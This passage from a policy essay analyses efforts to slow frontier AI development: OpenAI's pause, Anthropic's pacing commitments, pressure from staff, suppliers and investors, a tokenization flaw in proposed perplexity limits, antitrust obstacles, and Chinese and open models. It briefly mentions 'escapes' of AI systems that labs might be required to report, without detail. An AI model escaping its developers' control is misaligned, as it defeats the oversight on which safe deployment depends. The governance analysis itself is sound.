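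It is unclear how much pressure from staff or outsiders contributed to OpenAI's pause. The company cited the accidents and the test results, which would have alarmed executives without any campaign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Four senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Executives had reason to fear more departures, but Freedman is an outsider, and nobody has published evidence that this fear was the deciding factor.

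### What Anthropic will do without its rivals

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October, suggested that the company would do little on its own to slow AI. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic would let evaluators in but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. If it believes this, it has a strong reason not to slow the research that worries its staff.

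This reading fits *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written a month earlier. Of the paper's three steps, Anthropic committed on its own only to the first, embedded evaluators. The second needed other companies in democratic countries, and the third needed governments, including China's.

Anthropic went further on November 30, weeks after its listing. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

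Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but it weakens the claim that shareholders would never tolerate a voluntary delay.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays of a few weeks while competitors kept working. Neither has accepted a delay of many months, and both say that a longer slowdown has to cover their rivals. No lab has yet carried out the kind of long halt that some campaigners demand from a single company.

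### How pressure could reach several labs at once

Employees can make the same demand at several companies, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did. If staff at all the leading labs insisted on the same rule at the same time, no lab would fall behind the others by agreeing. Curi reports that any deal the companies make with one another or with the US government will have to satisfy their top scientists. Researchers could therefore block a weak agreement as well as ask for a strong one.

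Suppliers of computing power, such as Amazon, Google and SpaceX, could also put pressure on several labs at once. A cloud company could write the same condition, such as prompt reporting of escapes, into its contract with every lab, and the labs would struggle to find so much computing power elsewhere. But these suppliers earn billions from the labs, own shares in some of them and build competing models. A rule that Google imposed on Anthropic could look like an attempt to hold back a rival.

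Large fund managers have a clearer interest in making the whole industry safer. A fund that owns shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta doesn't gain much when one takes business from another, but it could lose on all four after a disaster. The fund could ask all four for the same safety report, but so far most investors have voted against such requests.

Industry standards could turn these separate demands into a common limit. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs agree not to train models past a certain level until they can understand and monitor them better. He suggested measuring that level partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better).

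Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out a flaw in the simplest version of these limits, which uses a model's average prediction error per token. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and labs divide text into them differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their average errors are 0.77 and 0.59. Under a limit of 0.70, only the second model would appear to have passed the limit. Averaging over letters instead of tokens would fix this, as long as every lab used the same test passages.

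Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed shared limits on November 30. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Without those details, a lab could support the idea without ever having to delay a model.

A law could supply the inspector and the penalty. It would also reduce displacement among American labs, because the same rules would apply to any American lab that customers switched to. Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement and a way to pace frontier development. Pressing one company to support such a law may do more than pressing it to follow the rules on its own, provided campaigners read the bill the company backs.

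### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. A lab can lawfully pause by itself, and a rival can normally do the same if it decides independently. If the two agree to delay their products, customers could argue that the agreement illegally restricts supply. A safety motive may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

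In June, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. By September, someone had filed a lawsuit alleging that four companies had coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so even a weak claim can make company lawyers nervous.

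AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics suspect that the leading companies would use a slowdown to keep newcomers out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his own company was winning it. An agreement that froze every company's position would benefit the leader most, whatever the leader's motives.

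The companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing test methods or reports of escapes is much easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. They can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, which antitrust law generally allows. A lab can therefore reasonably cite antitrust risk when it refuses a private pact on timing, but not when it declines to support legislation.

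### Chinese labs and open models

Neither an American law nor an agreement among American labs would bind Alibaba or DeepSeek. Few customers of a paused American lab would switch to a Chinese one right away, and the Pentagon certainly wouldn't. The more serious loss would be the American labs' lead. If they were six months ahead, a two-month pause would use up a third of it, and three such pauses would use up all of it.

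Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of export controls on chips. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking a safety agreement with China, and he thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. On this view, stricter controls would allow a longer slowdown, though they could also make China less willing to negotiate. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

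Staff protests would be risky to organize in China, but foreign business customers have some influence because they can require the same safety tests from Chinese suppliers as from American ones.

Models that anyone can download are even harder to influence. A company that stops buying from Anthropic and runs a free model on its own computers may pay no developer, so little or no revenue moves to a competitor. But the developer can't monitor misuse of the downloaded copies or recall them, so campaigners can influence such a model only before its release, by pressing the developer to test it and to withhold it if it fails.
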